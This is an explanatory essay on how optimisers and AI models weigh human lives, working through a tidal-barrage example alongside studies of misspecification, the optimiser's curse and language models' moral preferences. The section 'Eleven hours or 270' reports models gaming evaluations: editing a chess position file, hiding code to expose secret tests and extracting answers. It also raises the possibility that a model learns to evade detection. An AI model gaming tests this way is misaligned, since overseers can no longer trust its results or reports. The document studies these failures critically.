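Parncutt's estimate includes deaths from hunger, disease and violence as well as temperature. He expects a trillion tonnes of carbon to cause about a billion early deaths over one or two centuries, with a likely range of 300 million to three billion. Across that range, the bridge's break-even point would fall from 110 tonnes to 11. Parncutt works in musicology, and his estimate is an order-of-magnitude one drawn from many fields, so the similarity between his central figure and Bressler's doesn't strongly confirm either.

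The Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change* gives its rates in money, $36.6 and $17.1 a tonne, so comparing them with the bridge means pricing the deaths from collapse too. At the American value of a statistical life (VSL) and the Lab's 2% discount rate, 0.009 deaths spread over a century are worth about $55,000. To offset that, the weaker bridge would have to save about 1,500 tonnes at the higher rate, or 3,200 at the lower one. The basic bridge emits only 177 tonnes, so no design could save nearly that much.

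The same prices reverse the conclusion about the floor beam. When we counted deaths, saving 26 kg of steel was enough to justify the lighter beam. At $36.6 a tonne, it would have to save about 1.4 tonnes of steel, more than most such beams weigh. Part of the difference comes from discounting and from the Lab's allowance for people adapting to heat. But the Lab also values deaths according to regional income, so if an engineer put both prices into an optimiser, it would favour the heavier beam partly because the people harmed by the steel's emissions are poor.

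## Can an optimiser be trusted to pursue what its designers meant?

An engineer could put those prices into an optimiser without meaning to count people for less because they are poor, and the program would still be following her instructions exactly. Researchers call this *misspecification*, which means that the written objective leaves out or distorts something its designers care about. A flawed objective may do little harm in a program that compares two or three ordinary plans, but a program that searches millions is much more likely to find plans that score well because of the flaw.

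### The barrage with one instruction

Suppose the company lets an optimiser choose the tidal barrage's design, contracts and schedule within a fixed budget, and tells it to minimise expected deaths. The optimiser can't score a plan until somebody decides which deaths to count. The engineers choose deaths among people working on the site, which came to 1.6 on the faster schedule, and deaths from warming, estimated at Bressler's central rate.

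The program starts with the casting of caissons, the hollow concrete blocks that will form the barrage's wall. This is half of the work, and a yard abroad offers to do it. Suppose the yard's workers die at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, five times the rate on the British site. Moving 40,000 worker-years there cuts the expected deaths on site from 1.6 to 0.8 but adds four expected deaths at the yard. The recorded total falls by 0.8 while the true total rises by 3.2.

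The program can also buy carbon credits, each of which certifies that somebody elsewhere has avoided emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Credits for half a million tonnes add 113 lives to the score, as much as opening the barrage six months early. But if nine-tenths of them came from landowners who promised to spare forests they never intended to cut down, the credits would save only about 11 lives. If credits like these are cheaper than credits for real savings, the program will buy them, because it scores both kinds alike.

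The company had also planned to brief every builder about the risks and offer anyone who objected other work at the same pay. The briefings would delay the opening by a week, which would cause about four more climate deaths. The score doesn't include consent, so the program cancels the briefings. A strict aggregationist might accept that, but she would still object to the caisson yard, which kills more people, and to the credits, which waste money that could have saved lives.

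These are examples of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: once people aim at a measure, it stops being a good guide to what they wanted. Deaths on site were a fair guide to the danger of building the barrage only while nobody gained by moving the danger elsewhere. Other people can make the problem worse by profiting from the same weakness in the count, as a landowner does by selling doubtful credits.

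In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under certain assumptions, an optimiser reduces whatever its objective omits to the lowest possible level. In their model, people care about many features of the world, the objective includes only some of them, and every feature uses some of a limited stock of resources. If the optimiser stopped while an omitted feature, such as the time spent briefing builders, was still above its minimum, it would not yet have reached the best score. It could still raise its score by cutting that feature slightly and using the freed resources for a feature that the objective includes.

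One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the community's wellbeing. They value the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of the squares to 100 or less. The best possible total is 20, with 5 on each. If the program maximises only revenue and engagement, and no value can fall below zero, it ends with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14. As the program optimises, the total rises before it falls, and the early rise could persuade the designers that their objective was working.

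The proof depends on every feature competing for resources. That isn't always true on a building site, where a briefing might alert the manager to poor lighting and prevent an accident that would have stopped work. But an optimiser would keep the briefings for that reason only if somebody had put the effect into its model.

Adding the missing features to the objective doesn't guarantee safety either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to objectives that include everything people care about, and finds conditions under which maximising them can still be disastrous. In a simpler example, a single number between 0 and 1 describes the whole world, and the state that scores highest on the objective is the one people value least. A strong optimiser ends up in that state, while a weak one ends up in various states.

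*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that pursuing any fixed objective that judges only outcomes tends to end in catastrophe if the program is capable enough. The paper imagines a program that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on outages and simulated tests. The danger comes from the program's competence, because if it acted at random it would rarely get a code change accepted, which takes considerable skill, and so would do little damage. The paper proves that, under its conditions, designers could make such an objective safe only by supplying an impractically large amount of information about what they want.

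The proof assumes a program that knows how the world works and picks the best of all possible policies. A program choosing among a few hundred barrage plans falls far short of that assumption. Marklund and colleagues also point out that most known cases of AI systems exploiting their objectives have been harmless. They show that limiting a program's capability by the right amount can avoid the catastrophe and still produce something valuable. For the barrage, a simple limit would be to let the program choose the schedule and beam sizes but not the suppliers, credits or briefings.

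### A hundred equally good designs

An optimiser can mislead its users even if its objective is right, because it works from estimates. Suppose engineers estimate how many lives each of 100 barrage designs would save. The designs are in fact equally good, and each estimate is unbiased but has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 lives. The program picks the design with the highest estimate, which probably has a large, favourable error. On average, that estimate is about 50 lives too high.

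Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. For three equally good options, the expected overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations, and for ten it is 1.54. For larger numbers, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a formula that works for *n* options:

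$$\text{overestimate} \approx \big(0.2069\,\ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4 \text{ standard deviations}.$$

With 100 designs this comes to 2.5, or 50 lives. With a million designs, which a computer can easily search, it comes to nearly 4.9, or about 97 lives.

The options don't have to be equal for this to happen. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *V* be a design's estimated value and μ its true value. If the program picks design *a*, and design *b* is truly the best, then

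$$V_a - \mu_a \;\ge\; V_a - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b.$$

The first step holds because no design is truly better than *b*, and the second because no design has a higher estimate than *a*. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, which is the overestimate for the chosen design, averages zero or more.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, but more slowly than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected a mistake in their simulation. The table applies the corrected figures to three designs with equal gaps between them, keeping the error of 20 lives.

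| True gap between one design and the next | Overestimate as first published | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 lives | 17 lives | 33% |
| 20 lives | 4 lives | 11 lives | 73% |
| 40 lives | 1 life | 4 lives | 92% |
| 60 lives | 0 lives | 1 life | 98% |

Errors specific to one design, such as a wrong guess about the seabed under it, contribute more to the curse than errors shared by all the designs. Bressler's rate is shared, so if it is too high, it exaggerates the benefits of every design and seldom makes a poor one look better than a good one.

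The curse also affects which kind of design the program chooses. Suppose all 100 designs are still equally good, but 50 use familiar turbines, with an error of 5 lives, and 50 use an untested kind, with an error of 20. The best-looking familiar design will seem about 11 lives better than it is, and the best-looking untested one about 45, so the program will almost always choose an untested one. A search tends to favour options whose benefits people know little about, which is another reason to worry about the carbon credits.

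Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically and combining it with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose the designs' true values vary around a known average with standard deviation τ, the estimates have an error of σ, and both follow normal distributions. The analyst should then keep only a fraction

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

of a design's apparent advantage over the average. If τ is 10 lives and σ is 20, the fraction is a fifth. The best-looking of 100 designs will seem about 56 lives better than average, and the analyst should expect about 11. Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction leaves the ranking unchanged, but when the errors differ, the untested turbines lose more of their lead than the familiar ones.

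Ben-Haim asks where the analyst is supposed to get these probabilities. Somebody has to guess τ, with few barrages to base the guess on.

### A certain rescue or a gamble

Better data would shrink the errors behind the curse, but it wouldn't settle how cautious an optimiser should be. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a machine that decides where to send a rescue team. The team can go to one accident and certainly save one person, or go to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a program that maximises expected lives saved must choose it.

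Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds this choice neither irrational nor immoral. Economists can often explain such caution about money by saying that an extra £100 is worth less to somebody who already has £100. That explanation works here only if the third person's life is worth less than the first's.

The gamble looks better to someone setting one rule for a hundred such emergencies. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 below 0.5%. In her other example, a driverless car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. A cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 incidents, though, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing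 lanes kills about 200.

Thoma calls the question of whom the machine acts for the *moral proxy problem*. If it acts for individual users, it should sometimes be as cautious as they are. If it acts for a designer or regulator who controls thousands of machines, it should maximise the expected total, because that will almost certainly turn out better. Reasonable people differ about risk, so maximising the total takes away a decision they used to make for themselves, and it may leave a car's owner living with a choice she would never have made. But respecting everyone's caution means more people die. Thoma, writing for the London School of Economics, suggests that the right answer may vary with the context.

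The argument for the total is weaker for barrages than for rescues because it assumes independent outcomes. A hundred rescue teams are very unlikely to all have bad luck, but a hundred barrages could easily all fall short, because their benefits depend on the same uncertain number of deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide. If the true figure is at the negative end of Bressler's range, building more barrages increases the loss.

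Even if the gambles are independent, a hundred may be too few for gambling to reliably save more people. Thoma also considers a 34% chance of saving three people, which saves 1.02 lives on average, compared with one for the certain rescue. Over a hundred emergencies, always taking that gamble has about a 46% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the certain rescue. It would take roughly 27,000 emergencies to bring that chance down to 1%.

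### Four populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a single fixed objective at all. He relies on the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, who proved that some widely shared beliefs about which populations are better can't all be true. Suppose we score each person's wellbeing, with any score above zero meaning a life worth living, and compare these populations:

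1. A million people at 90.
2. The same million at 91, plus an enormous crowd at 1.
3. As many people as in the second population, all at 2.
4. As many people again, all at 3.

The second population seems no worse than the first, because the original million are better off and the new lives are worth living. If enough lives are added, the third seems at least as good as the second, because it removes the inequality and most people gain. The fourth is better than the third because everybody is better off, so it must also be better than the first. But many people also believe that some population of flourishing people is at least as good as any number of people whose lives are barely worth living. If the first population meets that description, it is also at least as good as the fourth, and no objective that gives each population a score can satisfy all these judgements.

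A barrage can raise such questions, because large projects affect how many people are born as well as who they are. Minimising deaths is an especially bad rule for answering them. Everybody who is born eventually dies, so a program that counted all deaths over several centuries would get a better score if fewer people were ever born. An engineer would surely rule out plans that improved the score this way, but she would then need another principle for comparing populations of different sizes, and Arrhenius's theorem limits her choice.

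Eckersley doubts that training the program on human choices would help if the result is still a single ranking, because people's choices contain the same conflict. Setting an exchange rate between total and average wellbeing doesn't work well either, since one can far outweigh the other when the population changes. He also thinks it would be irresponsible for designers to drop one of the principles while people disagree so much about which one to drop.

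Eckersley would make the objective uncertain instead. A system could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank, or attach a probability to each ranking. The uncertainty can't be made arbitrarily small, though, because any complete ranking breaks at least one of the *n* principles in a cycle. The probabilities of breaking each principle must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them must be 1/*n* or more. For the four populations, the system has to accept at least a 25% chance of being wrong about one of the four judgements. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems with certain and open-ended objectives would nearly always try to disempower other agents, including people.

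His argument is much stronger against a system that could shape whole populations than against one that chooses beam sizes. He says the theorems also apply to the value of a statistical life (VSL). But an agency comparing two guard rails can reasonably assume that the same people will exist either way, so Arrhenius's cycle doesn't arise.

### Eleven hours or 270

An ordinary optimiser can exploit mistakes in its objective but can't rewrite it, whereas AI systems that write and run code can sometimes interfere with the scoring. In early 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of AI, told several language models to win at chess against a much stronger program. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the position of the pieces.

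More capable models still behave this way. In June, METR (2026), which tests what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR's standard test uses more than 100 coding tasks to estimate the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. METR counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or broke the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

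The cheating made the test almost useless as a measure of ability. Sol's result is about 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating runs as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

Sol isn't an isolated case. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) says that OpenAI has also acknowledged the problem, and that its own report on Sol includes instances of cheating.

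These were software tests, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. But a company that asked such a model for the barrage's safest schedule might well let it write the risk calculation too. The easiest way to lower the calculated number of deaths could then be to change an assumption, and an engineer who saw only the final figure couldn't tell whether the schedule was actually safer.

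### Caps, doubts and second opinions

A cap on each worker's risk protects the builders even if the rest of the objective is badly wrong, but the program could meet the cap without reducing the expected number of deaths. If a limit of 10 in 100,000 ruled out the faster schedule, the program could replace the whole workforce halfway through. The barrage would open on time, but 20,000 builders would each run a risk of 8 in 100,000, so the expected deaths would still be 1.6.

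The cap also makes the program even more likely to send the caissons abroad. An additional limit on total deaths would close the rotating-workforce loophole, and counting the suppliers' workers would close the one involving the yard, but somebody has to think of each loophole before the program finds it. Capping the builders' risk also does not protect the farmer in Niger.

Treating the objective as uncertain helps when people disagree about the weights. Suppose a committee gives a 60% chance to the view that every death counts equally, and a 40% chance to the view that one builder's death counts for as much as 200 climate deaths. The faster schedule is better on the first view and the slower one on the second, because the slower schedule becomes better once a builder's death counts for more than about 141 climate deaths. One rule Eckersley suggests is to act only if the option most likely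 to be best leads the next by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision. With a margin of 30 percentage points, the program would ask for supervision, because the faster schedule leads by only 20.

The program must not average the two views. Averaging would give each builder's death a weight of about 81, and the program would choose the faster schedule without showing that anybody had doubted it. Uncertainty also covers only the views on the committee's list, so if neither of them mentions consent, the program still cancels the briefings. A manager who has to answer fifty such questions a day will probably start approving whatever comes up.

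The program could instead show several plans, leaving out the dominated ones and putting builders' deaths, climate deaths and cost in separate columns. The committee could then see what it was giving up without first agreeing on a weight. It might also ask about things the program didn't score, such as who is casting the caissons. But the program might already have left out a plan with proper briefings and slightly worse figures. The optimiser's curse affects this shortlist too, because a plan is more likely to be on it if its estimates were too favourable.

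Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell favour letting people revise the objective as they see its results. They show that, in theory, regular revision can produce value even under pessimistic assumptions about how the program behaves between revisions. This approach suits a website or a monthly shift rota, but it helps less with a sea wall, which is already built by the time anyone sees the results.

A second opinion is the most direct remedy for the optimiser's curse. If another team studied the winner of the 100 designs with fresh data, its estimate would on average be correct, and about 50 lives lower than the first. This would cost far less than the original comparison because the team would have to study only one design. It would need its own evidence, because reusing the first team's figure for deaths per tonne would repeat any mistake in it. The team should also visit the caisson yard, and read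 the code behind the risk calculation as well as the result.

Checkers need to be independent of the people they check, which is hard to arrange. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve what METR published. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It found some reassurance in how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model that seemed to cheat much less could worry METR more, since it might only have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't rule this out, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

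## How current AI models choose between lives

An ordinary optimiser weighs a builder's death against a climate death using λ, a value anyone can look up. Nobody wrote down such weights for a language model, so researchers have to infer them by giving the model many choices and calculating which weights would explain its answers. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the figures may not hold for the model a company would use today.

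### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which one each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. According to the conference version, they asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

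They then gave every outcome a score μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the formula

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

came as close as possible to the recorded choices. If two scores differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should pick the higher outcome about 84% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the scores correctly predicted 92% of the choices that the researchers had held back, compared with 50% when they fitted scores to random answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples went in a circle, as the vote on the barrage did.

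To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people and where they lived, and fitted a curve for each country:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that scores the same as one life in another. Suppose the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope, *a* = 1, but Japan's is 2.3 higher. One Japanese life then scores as much as ten American lives, because ln 10 is about 2.3. Mazeika and colleagues found roughly this rate for GPT-4o. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. It ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny ranking one country's people above another's when asked directly.

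A hidden weight of ten would not change the barrage's schedule, because the slower schedule is better only if a builder's death counts for more than about 141 climate deaths. But it could easily change the design of a bridge. Over a century, a thousand of the weaker low-carbon bridges would cause nine more deaths from collapse and 16 fewer from warming than a thousand bridges of the basic design. The weaker design is better if every death counts equally, but much worse if a driver's death counts as much as ten deaths from warming.

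The shape of the curve is just as troubling as the differences between countries. On a logarithmic curve, going from one life saved to two is worth as much as going from one million to two million. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its outcomes' scores. A model that did this exactly, with a logarithmic curve, would give the same score to certainly saving ten people and to a coin toss that saves either one or a hundred. The coin toss saves 50.5 people on average, about forty more than the certain rescue. Thoma defended people who prefer a certain rescue to a gamble, but in her example the gamble saved only half a life more on average.

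Delay matters too, since most climate deaths come late. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, much better than they fitted a constant discount rate. The difference is large over long periods. If both curves halve the value of something five years away, then at sixty years the constant rate leaves about 1/4,000 of the value and the hyperbolic curve leaves 1/13. But the questions were about money, so a model may not treat deaths the same way, and the pattern may not continue beyond five years.

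Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people who differed in characteristics protected by discrimination law. All nine showed significant biases, though the groups they favoured depended on the model and the dilemma.

### What an exchange rate measures

An exchange rate of ten to one could come from extreme favouritism or from a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives at stake. If the two countries' curves have the same slope and all the variances are equal, a rate of ten means that the model picks one Japanese life over one American life exactly as often as it picks ten American lives over one. That could be 99% of the time in both cases, which would be alarming. It could also be 60%, in which case the model leans only slightly towards Japan, and its worse fault is that it would often save one person when it could save ten.

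Forcing models to answer adds to the problem. A person who thinks that all lives count equally would refuse to choose between an American stranger and a Japanese one, or would toss a coin. The researchers' method allows for a coin toss, because a model that picks each option half the time gives both equal scores. But a model has to produce "A" or "B" every time, and a slight habit of favouring certain words could look like a view about whose life matters more. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally tried to refuse, replying that an AI has no moral preferences, and the researchers then sent a standard message telling the model to choose one of the options.

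Morally irrelevant wording can also change models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models responded differently when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about models' moral judgements could not be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options had distorted the results.

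Mazeika and colleagues have a partial answer. They averaged each model's choices over both orders of the options, so a model that always picked the first option would come out as indifferent. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest score more than 60% of the time. That is hard to explain if the scores measured only a habit of picking certain letters. But the scores didn't predict many of the choices, and a question about paintings is a weak test of how a model would treat people.

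The strongest reason for caution is that the models had to answer without reasoning first. Mazeika has said that exchange rates move much closer to one to one when a model reasons before it answers. A company planning a barrage would surely let the model reason, so it might never see a rate of ten to one. Such a rate might appear in a cheap program that makes thousands of quick decisions with reasoning switched off.

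### Rankings that change with the order

If a model ranks some harms above others, its choices should be consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this with short descriptions of people breaking seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and care for people's physical wellbeing. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers wrote each pair at six levels of severity, for a total of 126. They gave each of these to five models in both orders: GPT-5.2, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They asked which act was morally worse and measured the probability the model gave each answer before it produced any text.

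Each model therefore had 12 sets of choices, one for each combination of severity and order, making 60 sets in all. In 36 of them, the model's more likely answers fitted a single ranking of the seven principles. Only eight of those fitted decisively, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked principle with a probability of at least 90% in every pair. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with ten of its 12 sets fitting a ranking, six of them decisively. The researchers also tested whether a model might draw on several rankings at different times, as a person with mixed feelings might, but only 13 of the 60 sets fitted this pattern.

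Ranking 60% of sets consistently is a poor result for a model meant to rank moral values, but it is far from random. If a coin toss decided each of the 21 pairs, only about one set in 416 would form a consistent ranking. The result also conflicts less with Mazeika and colleagues' than it seems to. A set of seven principles contains 35 triples, and if each had an independent 1% chance of being circular, about 30% of sets would contain at least one circular triple, compared with the 40% that Wasson and colleagues found.

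The order of the options disrupted the rankings more. Swapping it changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm first in one order and second from last in the other. People are also sensitive to the order of options, and Wasson and colleagues don't claim that models are worse. But an official who asks a model to compare two schedules probably expects the same answer whichever schedule she types first.

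Averaging can hide this. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models produced a ranking much like most people's, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. Yet those average rankings matched none of the individual sets. To see how that can happen, suppose a military planner asks a model which of three kinds of collateral damage is worst: wounding civilians, destroying a temple or destroying an ally's tank.

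| How often the model calls the first worse than the second | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wounding civilians, destroying the temple | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Destroying the temple, destroying the tank | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Wounding civilians, destroying the tank | 40% | 90% | 65% |

Both sets go in a circle, in opposite directions, but the averages put civilians first, the temple second and the tank last. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the model had sensible, settled priorities. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders, which could hide the same kind of disagreement.

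The test was limited because Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning in all five models and left out Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't reveal the probabilities they needed. The acts at each level also weren't equally serious. Human raters had judged every example of physical harm worse than the matching example of disloyalty. This difference affects what the rankings mean, but it doesn't justify circular choices.

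### A preference for doing nothing

Advice on the barrage could also depend on which schedule is already in place. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested language models and a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas, looking for *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, which either gave advice or answered as if they were participants. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the good of the group. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed inaction and showed a stronger omission bias than people did.

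Cheung and colleagues confirmed the bias in a second study with 490 people, and found another that people did not share. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite action. Suppose the barrage's current plan is the slower schedule. If one manager asks whether to switch to the faster schedule and another asks whether to keep the slower one, a model with this bias answers "no" to both. The managers get opposite advice on a decision that affects about 113 lives.

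Omission bias is harder to call a mistake if causing a death really is worse than failing to prevent one. But that distinction is supposed to depend on what the company does to people, and a model that simply favours inaction will recommend keeping whichever schedule the company drew up first. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, Maier advises, "Do not uncritically rely on advice from large language models".

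### Easy cases and contested ones

Other researchers have asked how closely models' choices resemble the public's. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave driverless-car dilemmas like those on the Moral Machine website to 75 versions of language models. The smallest had 270 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest had about a trillion. Each version judged 10,000 crashes, or 5,000 if it reasoned at length before answering. Takemoto measured how strongly each of nine features, such as age or the number of people, affected a model's choices, and calculated the distance *D* between those nine effects and the human ones. For a model of size *S*, he found

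$$D \propto S^{-0.10}.$$

A model ten times larger is about 21% closer to the human answers. Halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger, which nobody is likely to build for this purpose. Size explained about half of the variation between models. Models that reasoned before answering were closer to people, especially if they were small. Newer models were no closer than older ones of the same size, but Takemoto treats that last result cautiously because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

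A smaller distance isn't clearly morally better, though Takemoto calls it better alignment. A car that followed the German commission and ignored age would differ from the website's visitors by 0.49 on age alone, so its total distance would be at least 0.49 however closely it matched them on the other eight features. A model could reduce its distance by giving more weight to age, or to whether a pedestrian looks fit.

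*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on choices between kidney patients that people had made in earlier experiments. The first test used 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents, and each model answered the full series 60 times. The models mostly agreed with the human majority that younger patients and lighter drinkers should come first. They disagreed with one another about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer.

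The researchers then tested the models on the eight invented patients whom 289 people had compared for the kidney-exchange study. Every model agreed with the public about the top two patients and the bottom two. For the four in between, people generally gave more weight to age than to drinking, while many of the models did the reverse. Some models based every choice on one fact. Both versions of DeepSeek always chose the younger patient, even if she drank heavily and had had cancer, whereas people sometimes chose an older patient over a young one with both problems.

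Models and people disagreed more on cases that earlier researchers had written to divide opinion. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of the 150 human respondents typically agreed on whom to choose, and the models agreed with them. When each patient was better in some respects, most models often chose the patient whom the human majority had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years a transplant would add and the hours a patient would work afterwards, and less to time on the waiting list. People were also willing to let having dependent children make up for a patient's record of serious crimes, but models often did not.

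A model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with the majority on a contested case, because the public may have bad reasons for preferring one patient and its answers aren't always stable. Hospitals should worry more about how little the models' answers varied. Across the first 14 pairs, 17% of human answers went against the majority, while the models went against their own usual answer between 0.2% and 6% of the time. Part of that gap is expected, because the human answers came from different people and each model is a single system. But if every hospital used the same model, the same kind of patient would lose everywhere, whereas different doctors would sometimes decide in that patient's favour.

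Models also rarely treated a choice as too close to make. When Dickerson and colleagues gave them the option of flipping a coin, the models used it far less than people did. Replacing the coin flip with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. This matters for any plan to let a program decide easy cases and pass hard ones to a person, because the program has to identify the hard ones.

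Further training helps models match people's choices more than it helps them flip a coin when people do. The researchers took 30 decisions from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on them, and tested the models on ten more decisions from each person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% correct to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree trained on the same data. The trained models started to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped.

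Mazeika and colleagues had a similar success when they trained a small Llama model to copy the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which language models played citizens drawn from American census data. The model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73% to 91%. This shows that developers can change a model's priorities, but not that real citizens would choose the new ones.

### Safety, consent and the price of an electric shock

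Companies also have to weigh values other than lives. In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) asked models to choose between values that can conflict in software, such as safety and users' autonomy. They screened 23 models, gave the trade-offs to the 15 most stable and reported results for eight in detail. The questions were set in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming, and the researchers ran each one 50 times. For comparison, they used human answers from an earlier survey of 607 members of the American public and 140 people who work on AI.

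The eight models consistently put safety above both autonomy and transparency. Both human groups leaned the same way, and the correlation between the models' answers and each group's was above 0.8. A model that applied that preference to the barrage might, like the optimiser with one instruction, cancel the builders' briefings because they delay the opening for the sake of consent. But safety in a streaming service is very different from safety on a building site, and the models' priorities changed when the task became more practical. They generally put privacy and fairness above performance in the abstract. When Yamani and colleagues asked them to rank actual software requirements, performance came first or second in three of the four settings.

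The closest these experiments come to estimating a value of a statistical life (VSL) is estimating a price for discomfort. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) told six models to act as a user's assistant and accept or refuse money on her behalf for waiting, walking, going hungry or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. They varied the payment from €0.10 to €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model would accept half the time. The table gives some of the results.

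| Model | An hour's wait | The same wait, with the user asking in the first person | A shock at half the user's pain tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €1.19 | €1.86 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €0.92 | €1.07 |
| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €4.41 | €1.33 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €2.49 | €148.74 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | €2.93 | Over €1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €6.74 | €4.77 |

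GPT-4o's price for the shock is about 140 times Llama's. Claude's and DeepSeek's prices for the shock are lower than their prices for an hour in a waiting room. Phrasing the question in the first person halved GPT-4o's price for the wait and more than doubled DeepSeek's. Most of the models also rejected free money in at least one setting, such as €1,000 for no wait. Official values of a life also differ between countries, but officials can explain where each figure came from. Cedro and colleagues conclude that the models are too erratic to make such decisions unsupervised.

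No model in these studies had to choose a beam, set a value of a statistical life (VSL) or weigh workers' deaths against deaths from climate change, but the same methods would work for all three. A researcher could describe the barrage, keep the builders' expected deaths fixed at 0.8, and vary the number of climate deaths from the delay until the model chose each schedule half the time. If that happened at eight climate deaths, the model's λ would be 10. She would then need to repeat the test with the order of the schedules swapped, with the other schedule as the existing plan, and with the model reasoning before it answered. The company would learn something useful about the model if λ stayed near 10 throughout, but if λ jumped between 1 and 200, it would know not to ask the model to make this choice.

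### Good answers and good reasons

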